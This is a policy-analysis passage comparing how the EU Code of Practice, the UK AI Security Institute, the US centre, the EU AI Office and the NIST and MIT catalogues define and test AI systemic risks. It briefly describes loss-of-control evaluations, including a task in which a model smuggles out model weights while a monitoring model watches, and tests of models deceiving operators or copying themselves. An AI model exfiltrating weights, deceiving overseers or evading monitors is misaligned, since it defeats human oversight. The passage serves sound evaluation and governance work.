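Researchers outside the companies have also begun to organise testing around the four risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) links each of 19 public benchmarks to a specific harm, and each harm to one of the four risks, because legal categories are broad and benchmarks usually measure narrow behaviours. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, uses the same four as its examples of risk categories in a report on safety benchmarks. Neither scheme has a ready-made place for a risk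 found only through the open search.

### What happens after identification

Once a signatory identifies a risk through either track, it must write risk scenarios and analyse the risk. Its evaluations must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so it has to do some exploring even within a named domain. It then models how the harm could come about and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages for probability and a range of euros for damage, or a single word such as "moderate".

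The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using the tiers and safety margin described in the first section. If it isn't, the company must hold the model back or add safeguards, and repeat the process from risk identification onwards. It reports the results to the AI Office in a *Model Report*, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Companies do not always have to run a complete new round of tests for a mandatory risk. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) lets them reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. It also relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a given risk. A model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different risk scenario, the model scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and no other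 known difference may materially increase the risk. Models released before the Code's publication can serve as references if the company knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. This is sensible for a minor update, but an undetected danger in the older model could pass to the new one without much further testing.

Scenarios are harder to write for manipulation than for the other domains. A campaign that sends personalised falsehoods to three million voters clearly belongs in the domain, and so does a chatbot that spends weeks manipulating one finance minister. Using a model to swindle one pensioner probably doesn't, although doing the same to a million pensioners might. The influence can also be unplanned, for example if a model that people consult about politics has a consistent slant. A company that writes only the voter scenario has nominally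 assessed the domain but may have missed much of the danger.

Signatories took up this problem in March 2026 at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which aims to make companies apply the Code coherently. According to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a report from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, participants discussed how to identify scenarios for harmful manipulation and how to forecast when models might reach higher levels of capability. The Code requires such forecasts for every risk that has tiers. It also requires every assessment to cover manipulation, but it had not settled what companies should look for, and they were still discussing this eight months after its publication.

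On 17 July 2026, the Taskforce returned to acceptance decisions and discussed *marginal-risk clauses*, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Under these clauses, a company might change its safety approach because competitors have released increasingly capable and possibly unsafe models. The AI Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. In California, "marginal risk" instead referred to what a model adds beyond earlier technology. Under the EU clauses, a competitor's release may affect how much risk a company accepts, but it can't remove a compulsory domain from the assessment.

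### Harm to public mental health

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot model and worries that long conversations could reinforce users' delusions or make some users dependent on it. This harm is not one of the four specified risks. It usually doesn't count as harmful manipulation either, because a model that agrees too readily with a distressed user isn't strategically distorting the beliefs of a large population. The company therefore has to consider the harm under the first track.

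A risk to mental health easily makes the list of candidates, because Appendix 1.1 gives "public mental health" as an example. A signatory that never considered it would have trouble claiming to have followed the Code. The company's own incident reports may also provide evidence. Serious harm to a person's mental health counts as a serious incident, which signatories must normally report within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, or within 10 days if someone dies. They must consider those incidents when they next identify risks.

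The company still chooses how to describe a candidate risk. "Harm to mental health" is so broad that older chatbots, search engines and social media all contribute to it. "Dependence among teenagers who talk to a voice model for several hours a day" is narrower, and a newer model may well make it worse. The choice affects the rest of the process because the first essential characteristic requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

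Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read that requirement. Under the first, the whole category of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Mental harm would not qualify, since older models can cause it too. But they point out that cyberattacks and disinformation would be excluded for the same reason, which makes this reading hard to reconcile with the Code's own list of mandatory risks.

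On the second reading, the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. The third reading is the broadest and requires only that the risk come from capabilities that advanced models have, even if older ones have them too. Hacker and his colleagues would prefer a more open test, but they conclude that the second reading prevails. It fits the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity, and the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models.

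The second reading gives the company considerable room for judgement. Suppose its old model reinforced a delusion in 4% of test conversations with simulated users in crisis, and the new one does so in 3%. The old model had 50 million users, and the company expects 200 million for the new one. If people use both models in the same way, the number of harmful conversations triples. The company can still argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, because the new model reinforces delusions in a smaller share of conversations.

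A regulator could answer that recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with reach as well as capability. That is a good argument for treating the harm as serious, but a weaker one on specificity, because Article 3(65) mentions reach in its test on market impact and not in its test on capabilities. The regulator would do better to ask whether the company had measured the right thing. If the new model remembers earlier conversations and speaks in a convincing voice, it may hold a vulnerable user's attention for hours in a way the old one could not, and a test of single conversations would miss that.

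The other two tests are easier to meet. The harm can spread along the value chain if other businesses build the model into companion apps, tutoring services or health advice. Impact on the EU market is more debatable. A company that reads this test in narrow, commercial terms might count only lost working days and treatment costs. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading, in which the market includes the rights and protections that EU law builds into it. A mental health problem could meet the test on either reading if it affected enough people, but the Code doesn't specify how many.

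If the company decides that the risk is systemic, it must carry out the full assessment. Otherwise, the Code requires no further assessment of that risk in this round. In its Model Report, the company must describe how it searched for risks and justify the systemic risks it found. Measure 7.3, which sets out the report's contents, does not expressly require a list of rejected candidates with the reason for each. The company must keep track of its key decisions and give that information to the AI Office on request, so the office can find out why mental health was dropped if it knows to ask.

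EU law treats the same harm differently on a large online platform. The Digital Services Act applies its risk-assessment rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It names public health and serious harm to mental well-being among the risks they must assess, and its preamble mentions behavioural addiction. A social network of that size that built the chatbot into its service would have to consider the harm under that law. The AI Act would then presume that the corresponding model duties had been met, unless significant risks emerged that the platform rules did not cover. If the company offers the chatbot through its own smaller app, only the Code's open search covers the harm, and the company may reject it as a candidate.

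### The drafters' reasons and the discretion objection

Samwald and colleagues explain at the start of Appendix 1.4 that they considered the types, nature and sources of risk when specifying the four risks, and also took account of international approaches, as the Act directs. In effect, the drafters carried out the first track once on behalf of every signatory. No company can now argue that cyberattack is not specific enough to advanced models or that its effect on the market is too small. Companies, testers and the AI Office know in advance which evaluations to prepare.

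The chapter's recitals give the reasons for continuing the search. They invoke the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed because the scientific data are insufficient, and they say companies should consider where trends in adoption and research lead. They also say the chapter should be interpreted according to its purpose, because AI is developing quickly. Another recital says scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which explains why the drafters did not require a full assessment for every example in Appendix 1.1. That requirement would have meant weeks of expert work on non-human welfare even for a model that posed no unusual danger to animals.

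Hacker and colleagues object that the open route is too indirect. They argue that the Code clearly focuses on the four specified risks and that it is uncertain whether providers and the AI Office will consider others in practice. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make the related argument that providers' wide discretion, together with industry's role in setting standards, could weaken the constraints on AI systems that act with little supervision.

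The incentives support this objection. A company that recognises mental harm as systemic has to run evaluations, hire expert staff and make a decision that might delay its release, while a company that rejects it only has to write an internal note. Even a conscientious team may prefer the interpretation that saves a month before launch. The specificity requirement makes it easier to reject the risk, and the drafters could not have removed that requirement because it is part of the Act. Hacker and his colleagues propose that legislators define systemic risk by the harm alone, and use computing power, capability or company size only to decide which providers have duties. Then the company in the example could no longer reject mental harm on the grounds that an older chatbot also caused it.

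The open search does have some force, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. Where there is doubt, the Code requires companies to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm is. A company that had reported a series of suicides connected with its model would struggle to justify leaving mental health out of its next assessment. The AI Office can also publish evidence about a neglected danger, which signatories must then take into account when they compile their list of candidate risks. They can still conclude that the risk isn't systemic, but rejecting it without explanation becomes much harder to defend.

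## The mandates of government AI testing institutes

In the UK, ministers decide which AI risks the government tests for. They can change the list by announcing the change in a speech, because no statute sets the agenda of the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute's mandate does not bind developers, but it determines what a large team of government scientists works on, and those scientists can test some models before release.

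### The UK institute's founding remit

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set the new body the task of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. It named four areas for early evaluations:

- *dual-use capabilities* that could help attackers, such as skill in cybercrime, biology, chemistry or persuasion;
- *societal impacts*, including psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination;
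- *system safety and security*, meaning how well a model's safeguards withstand attack;
- *loss of control*, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

The institute hired Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, to lead its societal impacts work, according to an AI Safety Institute progress report.

According to an early account of its approach, the AI Safety Institute initially limited its testing to risks that were significant and plausible, and that it or a partner had the expertise to assess. The expertise requirement favours dangers that governments already know well, such as nerve agents and network intrusions, because they employ people who understand them. In 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology offered £950,000 for help with evaluations in chemistry and biology.

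### The change from safety to security

On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would study. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

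Excluding bias changed the institute's remit more than excluding freedom of speech, which was not among the four evaluation areas of 2023. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure and noted that the institute had started with the aim to "explore all the risks".

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which lists biased outputs and discrimination among its evaluation priorities. He may still have been right about how the staff spent their time, since the paper described planned work rather than work already done.

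In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would instead address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which promotes safe and responsible adoption across the economy. As he described them, neither programme tests the newest models before release. He also wrote that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, so loss of control stayed in the remit even though the press release had not listed it.

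### The institute's work before and after the change

A month before the renaming, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) invited suppliers to discuss research worth an estimated £19.5 million over three years. It already listed criminal misuse, so the new team continued an existing interest. The framework also listed "Wider Societal Impacts of AI" but did not name bias.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published by early May 2025 (techUK, 2025), sets out the institute's planned research under its new name. It covers six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced models make worse, and solutions that a government-backed body is best placed to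 deliver.

| Risk | Founding remit, November 2023 | Supplier notice, January 2025 | Kyle's announcements, February 2025 | Research agenda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyberattack | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Crime more broadly | Cybercrime only | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Named | Named |
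| Persuasion and manipulation | Named | Named | Not named | Named |
| Wider effects on society | Named | Named | Not named | Named |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Not named | Excluded | Not named |

The agenda still covers persuasion and societal effects, although Kyle had not mentioned them as priorities. Bias, which he expressly excluded, does not appear among the agenda's domains or their examples. In this case, at least, the mandate's exclusions restricted the work much more than its stated priorities did.

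The six domains get different kinds of testing. For cyber misuse, the institute had built more than 80 automated evaluations and supplemented them with *expert probing*, in which specialists work with a model to find the limit of its abilities. It also planned uplift studies with less skilled participants. The domain covers AI that attacks on its own and AI that supports a human attacker, which California's definition probably leaves out.

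For autonomous systems, the institute had built 50 tasks that test whether a model can copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, while it completes a legitimate job and another model watches for signs of theft. The criminal misuse team sent models a large set of requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without alerting the auditors. A language model then graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. According to the agenda, these tests used only text and single requests, and measured whether a model complied, not how much its answer would help a criminal.

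The UK institute's research on human influence relies on volunteers. In one experiment, a player acting as a detective questions another player, who may be lying, and tries to work out that player's gender. A chatbot can take either role, so the researchers can compare its skill at deception with a person's. They also planned to study whether a model's advice on health or relationships helps or harms the people who rely on it. The institute can study such harm without deciding whether it meets a legal definition, whereas an EU company might dismiss it as not systemic.

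Societal resilience was new in 2025. The team looks for problems such as overreliance on AI, unstable markets caused by interacting agents, and job losses, mostly through interviews, case studies and data on how people use AI. This work may well detect harms that a laboratory test would miss, but it does not produce a score that could delay a model's release.

Recent work follows the same lines. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's home page features a large study of AI persuasion, published in *Science*, and a cyber evaluation of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the evaluation, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Both models are Chinese, so the evaluation is also the kind of testing that Kyle ordered in his letter.

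The 2025 mandate explains only some of the emphasis on security, because it partly ratified what the institute's scientists were already doing. The institute was paying for chemical and biological evaluations the year before, and Kyle justified the change by pointing to 18 months of growth in the capabilities most relevant to national security.

Government spending has since shifted further towards security. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists an extra £120 million for the institute in the October 2026 Budget, £165 million for a biosecurity initiative and £154 million for cyber defences. A further £40 million will set up a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to recent security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. By comparison,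 the government promises £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Much of the security money will pay for defences rather than model testing, so these sums are better evidence of the government's priorities than of the institute's timetable.

### The US centre

The United States and Singapore also set up national bodies to evaluate AI in 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said the American and British institutes would work "in lockstep", in comments attached to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

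The British and American institutes changed their names within months of each other. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose mandate concentrates on national security and includes assessing foreign models. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats, won a CAISI contract to develop biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). The British and American governments still cooperate. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the UK institute was evaluating the latest generation of models in October 2026, after working with developers and the US government.

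### The European AI Office's tender

Unlike the UK institute, the European AI Office enforces a law. Under the AI Act, it can monitor companies' compliance and evaluate models itself, and the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model. But the Act does not tell the office which tests to run, so it has to set a testing agenda too, which it has done partly through its purchasing decisions.

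In 2025, the office sought contractors for six packages of work, or *lots*, with a total value of €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, names five lots after risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical risks". These five lots share a list of tasks, although their scope varies:

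- run workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds;
- develop new evaluation tools that only the Commission can use;
- fit existing public evaluations into the same framework;
- write a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments;
- carry out complex evaluations on request, such as red-teaming and uplift studies;
- brief the office regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards.

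The sixth lot provides the software, cloud support and methods for testing models that act as agents.

The private tools matter because a developer could train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without making it safer. The thresholds may matter more, because each company sets its own risk tiers under the Code and the AI Office has until now had little to compare them with. If a company sets its cyberattack limit far above the one in the office's risk model, the office can at least ask the company to explain the difference.

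The budget is small for this much work. Split equally over six lots and three years, it comes to about €500,000 per lot per year, which would pay for a few specialists.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that the consortium it leads had won the CBRN lot. It will work with two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors for three years. SecureBio will contribute its Virology Capabilities Test, write new tests for threats that current ones miss, and measure how experts perform for comparison. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

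The consultancy Technopolis won the sociotechnical lot, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) lists a risk-modelling approach, assessment tools, a technical compliance toolkit and regular monitoring reports among the project's tasks. The project started in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028.

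A *sociotechnical* risk generally means one that arises both from a technology and from how people and institutions use it, such as discrimination in hiring. The tender notice neither defines the term nor explains why these risks have a separate lot when the Code does not make them compulsory. The office announced the tender after the Code's third draft had already set out the four compulsory risks, so the lot was not left over from an earlier list.

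The most likely reason is legal. The notice bases the work on the office's power to investigate systemic risks under the Act, which defines them more broadly than the Code's four risks. The office also needs its own tests outside those four to check companies' open search well. If a company decided that its model's bias against older job applicants was not a systemic risk, the office could use a risk model and measurements from this lot to dispute that decision. However, the lot does not require any company to run the same tests, and the office still has to decide which sociotechnical risks to examine first.

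The same few organisations now advise several governments. SecureBio works for both CAISI and the Commission, while SaferAI, besides its EU contract, reviewed the UK institute's risk assessment methods for about £64,000. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the notice for that contract, records a single bid and justifies the direct award by an absence of competition for technical reasons. Using the same advisers makes it easier for governments to share methods, but it may also give them the same blind spots.

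The AI Office is also considering closer access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, announces a workshop on *embedded evaluations*, in which outside experts work within a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. One question for the workshop is which systemic risks suit this method. Loss of control seems a good candidate, because evaluators could watch how a company uses its unreleased models. The method would reveal less about harms that appear only when millions of people use a product.

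### The tests available for the Code's four risks

Testers have much better tools for some risks than for others. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) sorts existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) under the Code's four compulsory risks. He describes cybersecurity benchmarks as quite mature and reports several efforts under way on biological and chemical weapons. Tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

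His examples show that tests for the last two, manipulation and loss of control, are still far from measuring the risks themselves. In one manipulation test, an AI tries to persuade another AI to give it money, which provides little evidence of whether it could mislead a large human population. For loss of control, he cites METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This measures how much a model can do alone, and a model could score highly without ever resisting its operators. The UK institute's experiments with volunteers and its tasks on self-copying come closer to measuring these dangers.

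Vanschoren also observes that the Code puts more emphasis on security and misuse than most earlier safety research did, and less on the content a model produces, including biased content. As a result, the Code requires an assessment of manipulation, for which tests are still immature, but leaves bias to the open search, even though researchers have already published many tests for it.

To limit the cost, he proposes cheap screening for all general-purpose models, followed by specialised tests for those highly capable or intended for high-risk uses. The screening would cover manipulation and loss of control from the start. He aims to help regulators decide which models count as systemic risks. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

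### The case for a security focus and the case against it

The UK government argued in its 2023 paper that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. The argument holds for tests that depend on classified information. A university can't judge whether a model's answer fills a gap in a real weapons programme if it doesn't know where the gaps are. By contrast, many researchers outside government can test a released model for bias. Even for national security, "only" is too strong, since the EU has hired private organisations to test for biological threats.

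A narrow mandate also keeps scarce specialists working on the most serious dangers. The institute has never had the capacity to evaluate every model, and work on one domain leaves less time for others.

In an excerpt from *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not there to decide what counts as bias. Officials who ruled on which political opinions a chatbot may express would indeed exceed a scientific role.

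But this is a weak reason to exclude all work on discrimination. A scientist can give a model 2,000 pairs of job applications, each pair identical except for the applicant's name, and report how often the model prefers one group. Ministers, courts or voters can then decide whether the difference is acceptable. The institute already takes this approach to manipulation, even though people disagree just as much about what separates it from ordinary persuasion.

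The stronger objection is that if bias testing is left to outsiders, most of the evidence will come after the harm has begun. Most academics do not see models before release, but the institute sees some while the developer can still change them easily. If it finds a serious bias at that stage, the developer can correct it before an employer or a hospital builds the model into its systems.

Another drawback of a security focus is secrecy. The research agenda gives no details of the work on dual-use science, and the institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods. Secrecy is reasonable for tests involving pathogens, but it prevents the public from checking whether the tests are any good.

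The institute also depends on developers' cooperation, which may limit the reach of any mandate. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as following a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. A minister can quickly add discrimination back to the institute's remit, but without a statute can't make a company hand over an unreleased model for testing.

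## Broad catalogues of harm from NIST and MIT

Laws and ministerial mandates start with a choice of which dangers matter most. Two catalogues instead cover a wide range of harms, from chemical weapons to biased hiring, and leave users to decide which ones to test for. One comes from NIST, the US standards institute, and the other from a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland.

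Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) argue in *The AI Risk Repository*, the paper behind the MIT catalogue, that having many partial lists of risks can hide dangers. One reason is that writers use the same word for different problems. "Privacy" can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that a government uses AI to watch people. A company that has tested for leaks may report that it has covered privacy, and a reader may wrongly conclude that it has considered surveillance too.

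A full list also makes it easier to tell whether a risk was left out deliberately or by oversight. The UK institute's research agenda does not mention bias, and outsiders know that this was deliberate only because a minister announced it. Users with different priorities can also start from the same catalogue. A hospital that buys a chatbot has more reason to test it for false medical statements than for help with nerve agents, while the developer may reasonably test for the latter first.

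### The 12 risks in NIST's profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), numbered AI 600-1, is a companion on generative AI to the general framework of January 2023. The two share a main title, but the word "profile" is in the 2024 volume's subtitle. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required NIST to write it. NIST drew on public comments, consultations and an open working group, and asked for feedback on a draft in April 2024, three months before the final version.

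| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model states confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, stereotyping, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data |
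| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing resources that models consume |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Amplified social biases, unequal performance between groups, and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional entanglement, or unwarranted distrust of a system |
| Information integrity | Easier production of misinformation and disinformation |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves |
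| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data and software from third parties that nobody has properly checked |

NIST included only risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and for which some empirical evidence already existed. It left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. As a result, no entry covers a model that evades its developer's control, although that risk is on both California's list and the EU's list of compulsory risks.

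Asking for evidence is a reasonable way to keep a catalogue manageable, but the catalogue then becomes outdated quickly. NIST reported that language models gave minimal help with chemical and biological weapons beyond what a search engine offers. The studies behind that statement are more than two years old and tested much weaker models than today's. NIST said future editions might add risks as evidence appeared.

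Most of the document consists of suggested actions. LatticeFlow AI's *NIST / AI 600-1 GenAI Profile*, a page in a software vendor's catalogue, counts more than 200. NIST sorts them under the govern, map, measure and manage functions of the 2023 framework. Each action has a code and is tagged with one or more of the 12 risks. For example, GV-1.3-003, the third action under "Govern 1.3", is to make a plan, before developing highly capable models, for periodic tests for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities. It is tagged with CBRN and information security.

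A tester can collect every action tagged with a given risk, but the tags are unreliable. One recommended action is to attack a model to see whether it reveals training data, biometric details or users' locations. This is a privacy test, yet its tags are human-AI configuration, information integrity and intellectual property, so a search for "Data Privacy" would miss it. Another action has the tag "Civil Rights violations", which isn't one of the 12 risks.

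The number of actions listed under a risk is also a poor measure of how serious the risk is. The working group limited itself to governance, the origin of digital content, testing before deployment, and disclosure of incidents, and the suggested actions mainly address those subjects. That is why the profile has so many actions on tracing the origin of images and text.

### Legal force and the 2025 instruction to revise

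NIST offers the profile for voluntary use, and an organisation that adopts it still decides which actions apply. State laws give it some indirect force. Under California's SB 53, a large developer may have to say what it does with NIST's work, but it doesn't have to adopt the profile's list of 12 risks. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 goes further by giving a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and shows that it substantially complies with the most recent version of the profile, or with another recognised framework.

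For a time, federal agencies had a firmer duty to assess AI. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-24-10, that required them to assess certain AI systems before use, in line with NIST's framework. They write as if the memorandum were still in force, but the budget office replaced it in April 2025.

The executive order behind the profile is also no longer in force, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, his administration told the Commerce Department to have NIST revise the risk management framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction applies to the general framework and doesn't mention the profile. But three of the profile's 12 risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) cover the same or closely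 related subjects, so a revision that left them alone would be inconsistent.

In April 2026, NIST's website still offered the July 2024 edition, which it cites as Autio, Schwartz and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It is unclear from that record whether NIST has revised the general framework or is preparing a new profile. Because the Texas defence refers to the most recent version, a federal decision to delete the entry on bias would change what a Texas company needs to show, without any vote by Texas legislators.

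### How the MIT team built its repository

The MIT team collected existing lists of AI risks, whereas NIST asked people about risks. In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases and preprint servers for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. This search, citation follow-up and expert suggestions produced 17,288 unique records. The team read the titles and abstracts of 7,945 of these, using software that reordered the records after each decision to put those most likely to be relevant first. They stopped when further reading seemed unlikely to find anything relevant.

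The paper reports a weakness in this shortcut. The team already considered four papers essential, and the software's first model placed one of them several thousand records down the queue. A second model found it almost at once. The team also consulted experts and checked citations, which should have caught most other papers that the software ranked too low.

The team read 91 documents in full, and 43 qualified. It later added 31 from recommendations, for a total of 74. The set includes NIST's profile but excludes documents that are not in English or that cover only one sector, such as medicine, or only one type of risk.

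Five researchers then copied each risk into a database in its original wording. The database has grown with each edition. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the December 2025 version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. As of the March 2026 edition of the paper, the database holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, in seven domains and 24 subdomains.

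The same danger can appear many times among the database's 1,725 entries, because the database keeps each document's own categories and subcategories. For instance, three of the 74 documents are successive classifications by Laura Weidinger and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, and they overlap considerably.

To sort the entries, the researchers took an existing classification, tried to fit a sample of risks into it, changed it where risks did not fit, and repeated the process three times. This produced two taxonomies. The *causal taxonomy* records how a document says a risk arises:

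- **entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes it;
- **intent:** whether it is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal;
- **timing:** whether it occurs before or after deployment.

Each of these has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. The sources attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and 35% each to intentional and unintentional causes. The split by timing is far less even, with 62% of risks placed after deployment and 13% before it. A list drawn from this literature would therefore contain little about laboratory accidents, such as a model causing damage during training.

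The *domain taxonomy* groups risks by hazard or harm. It began as Weidinger's 2022 classification of risks from language models, which had six areas. Many risks did not fit, especially AI systems' own failures, so the team added a seventh. The last column of this table matches NIST's risks to the domains by comparing their definitions.

| MIT domain | Subdomains | Related NIST risks |
|---|---|---|
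| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | Harmful bias; hateful content; obscene content |
| Privacy and security | Compromised privacy; attacks on AI systems | Data privacy; information security; value chain, in part |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | Confabulation; information integrity |
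| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | CBRN; information security; information integrity |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | Human-AI configuration |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | Environmental impacts; intellectual property, in part |
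| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | CBRN, information security and value chain, each in part |

The last two domains are the most widely covered, each appearing in more than 75% of the source documents. Only two documents (3%) discuss AI welfare and rights, the rarest subdomain. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems conflict, collude or pass failures to one another, appear in 7%. Documents cover an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range of one to 20.

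These percentages show how often documents mention a risk, not how dangerous it is. Only two documents cover AI welfare, perhaps because most writers consider it unimportant or speculative, or have not thought about it. The figures also depend on individual judgement, because a single researcher usually coded each risk and chose the one subdomain that fitted best. Help with a biological weapon, for example, could go under weapons or dangerous capabilities. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

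It is better to cite the subdomains by name than by number, because two of the numbers differ between sources. In the March 2026 paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. The project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses these two numbers.

### Testing for harmful bias with each catalogue

NIST groups several problems under "harmful bias or homogenization". A model may amplify existing prejudice, as when an image generator draws too few women in pictures of judges. It may also work worse for some groups or languages. *Homogenization* means that outputs become too uniform, which can happen when developers train a model largely on text generated by other models.

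The MIT taxonomy separates "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", which covers unequal treatment, often by race or gender, from "unequal performance across groups", which covers accuracy that depends on who the user is. This helps testers because a model that refuses more loan applications from one group needs a different test from a speech system that misunderstands a dialect. The causal coding also helps a little. The sources present 78% of the risks in the discrimination subdomain as unintentional, which suggests testing ordinary use rather than having a tester play an attacker.

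A definition alone doesn't give a tester anything to calculate, and the MIT catalogue has no tests. NIST recommends existing question sets, such as pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and several standard measures of fairness. But the tester still has to choose among those measures, which can give conflicting results.

Suppose an employer uses a model to shortlist job applicants from two groups, with these invented results:

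| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 50 | 70 |
| Total shortlisted | 450 | 310 |

*Demographic parity* compares the share of each group that the model selects. The shares are 45% and 31%, so the model fails by 14 percentage points. *Equal opportunity* compares only the qualified applicants, and the model passes because it selects 80% of them in both groups. *Equalized odds* compares the unqualified applicants as well, and the model passes again because it selects 10% of them in each group. All three measures are on NIST's list, but an auditor would report discrimination only if they preferred demographic parity.

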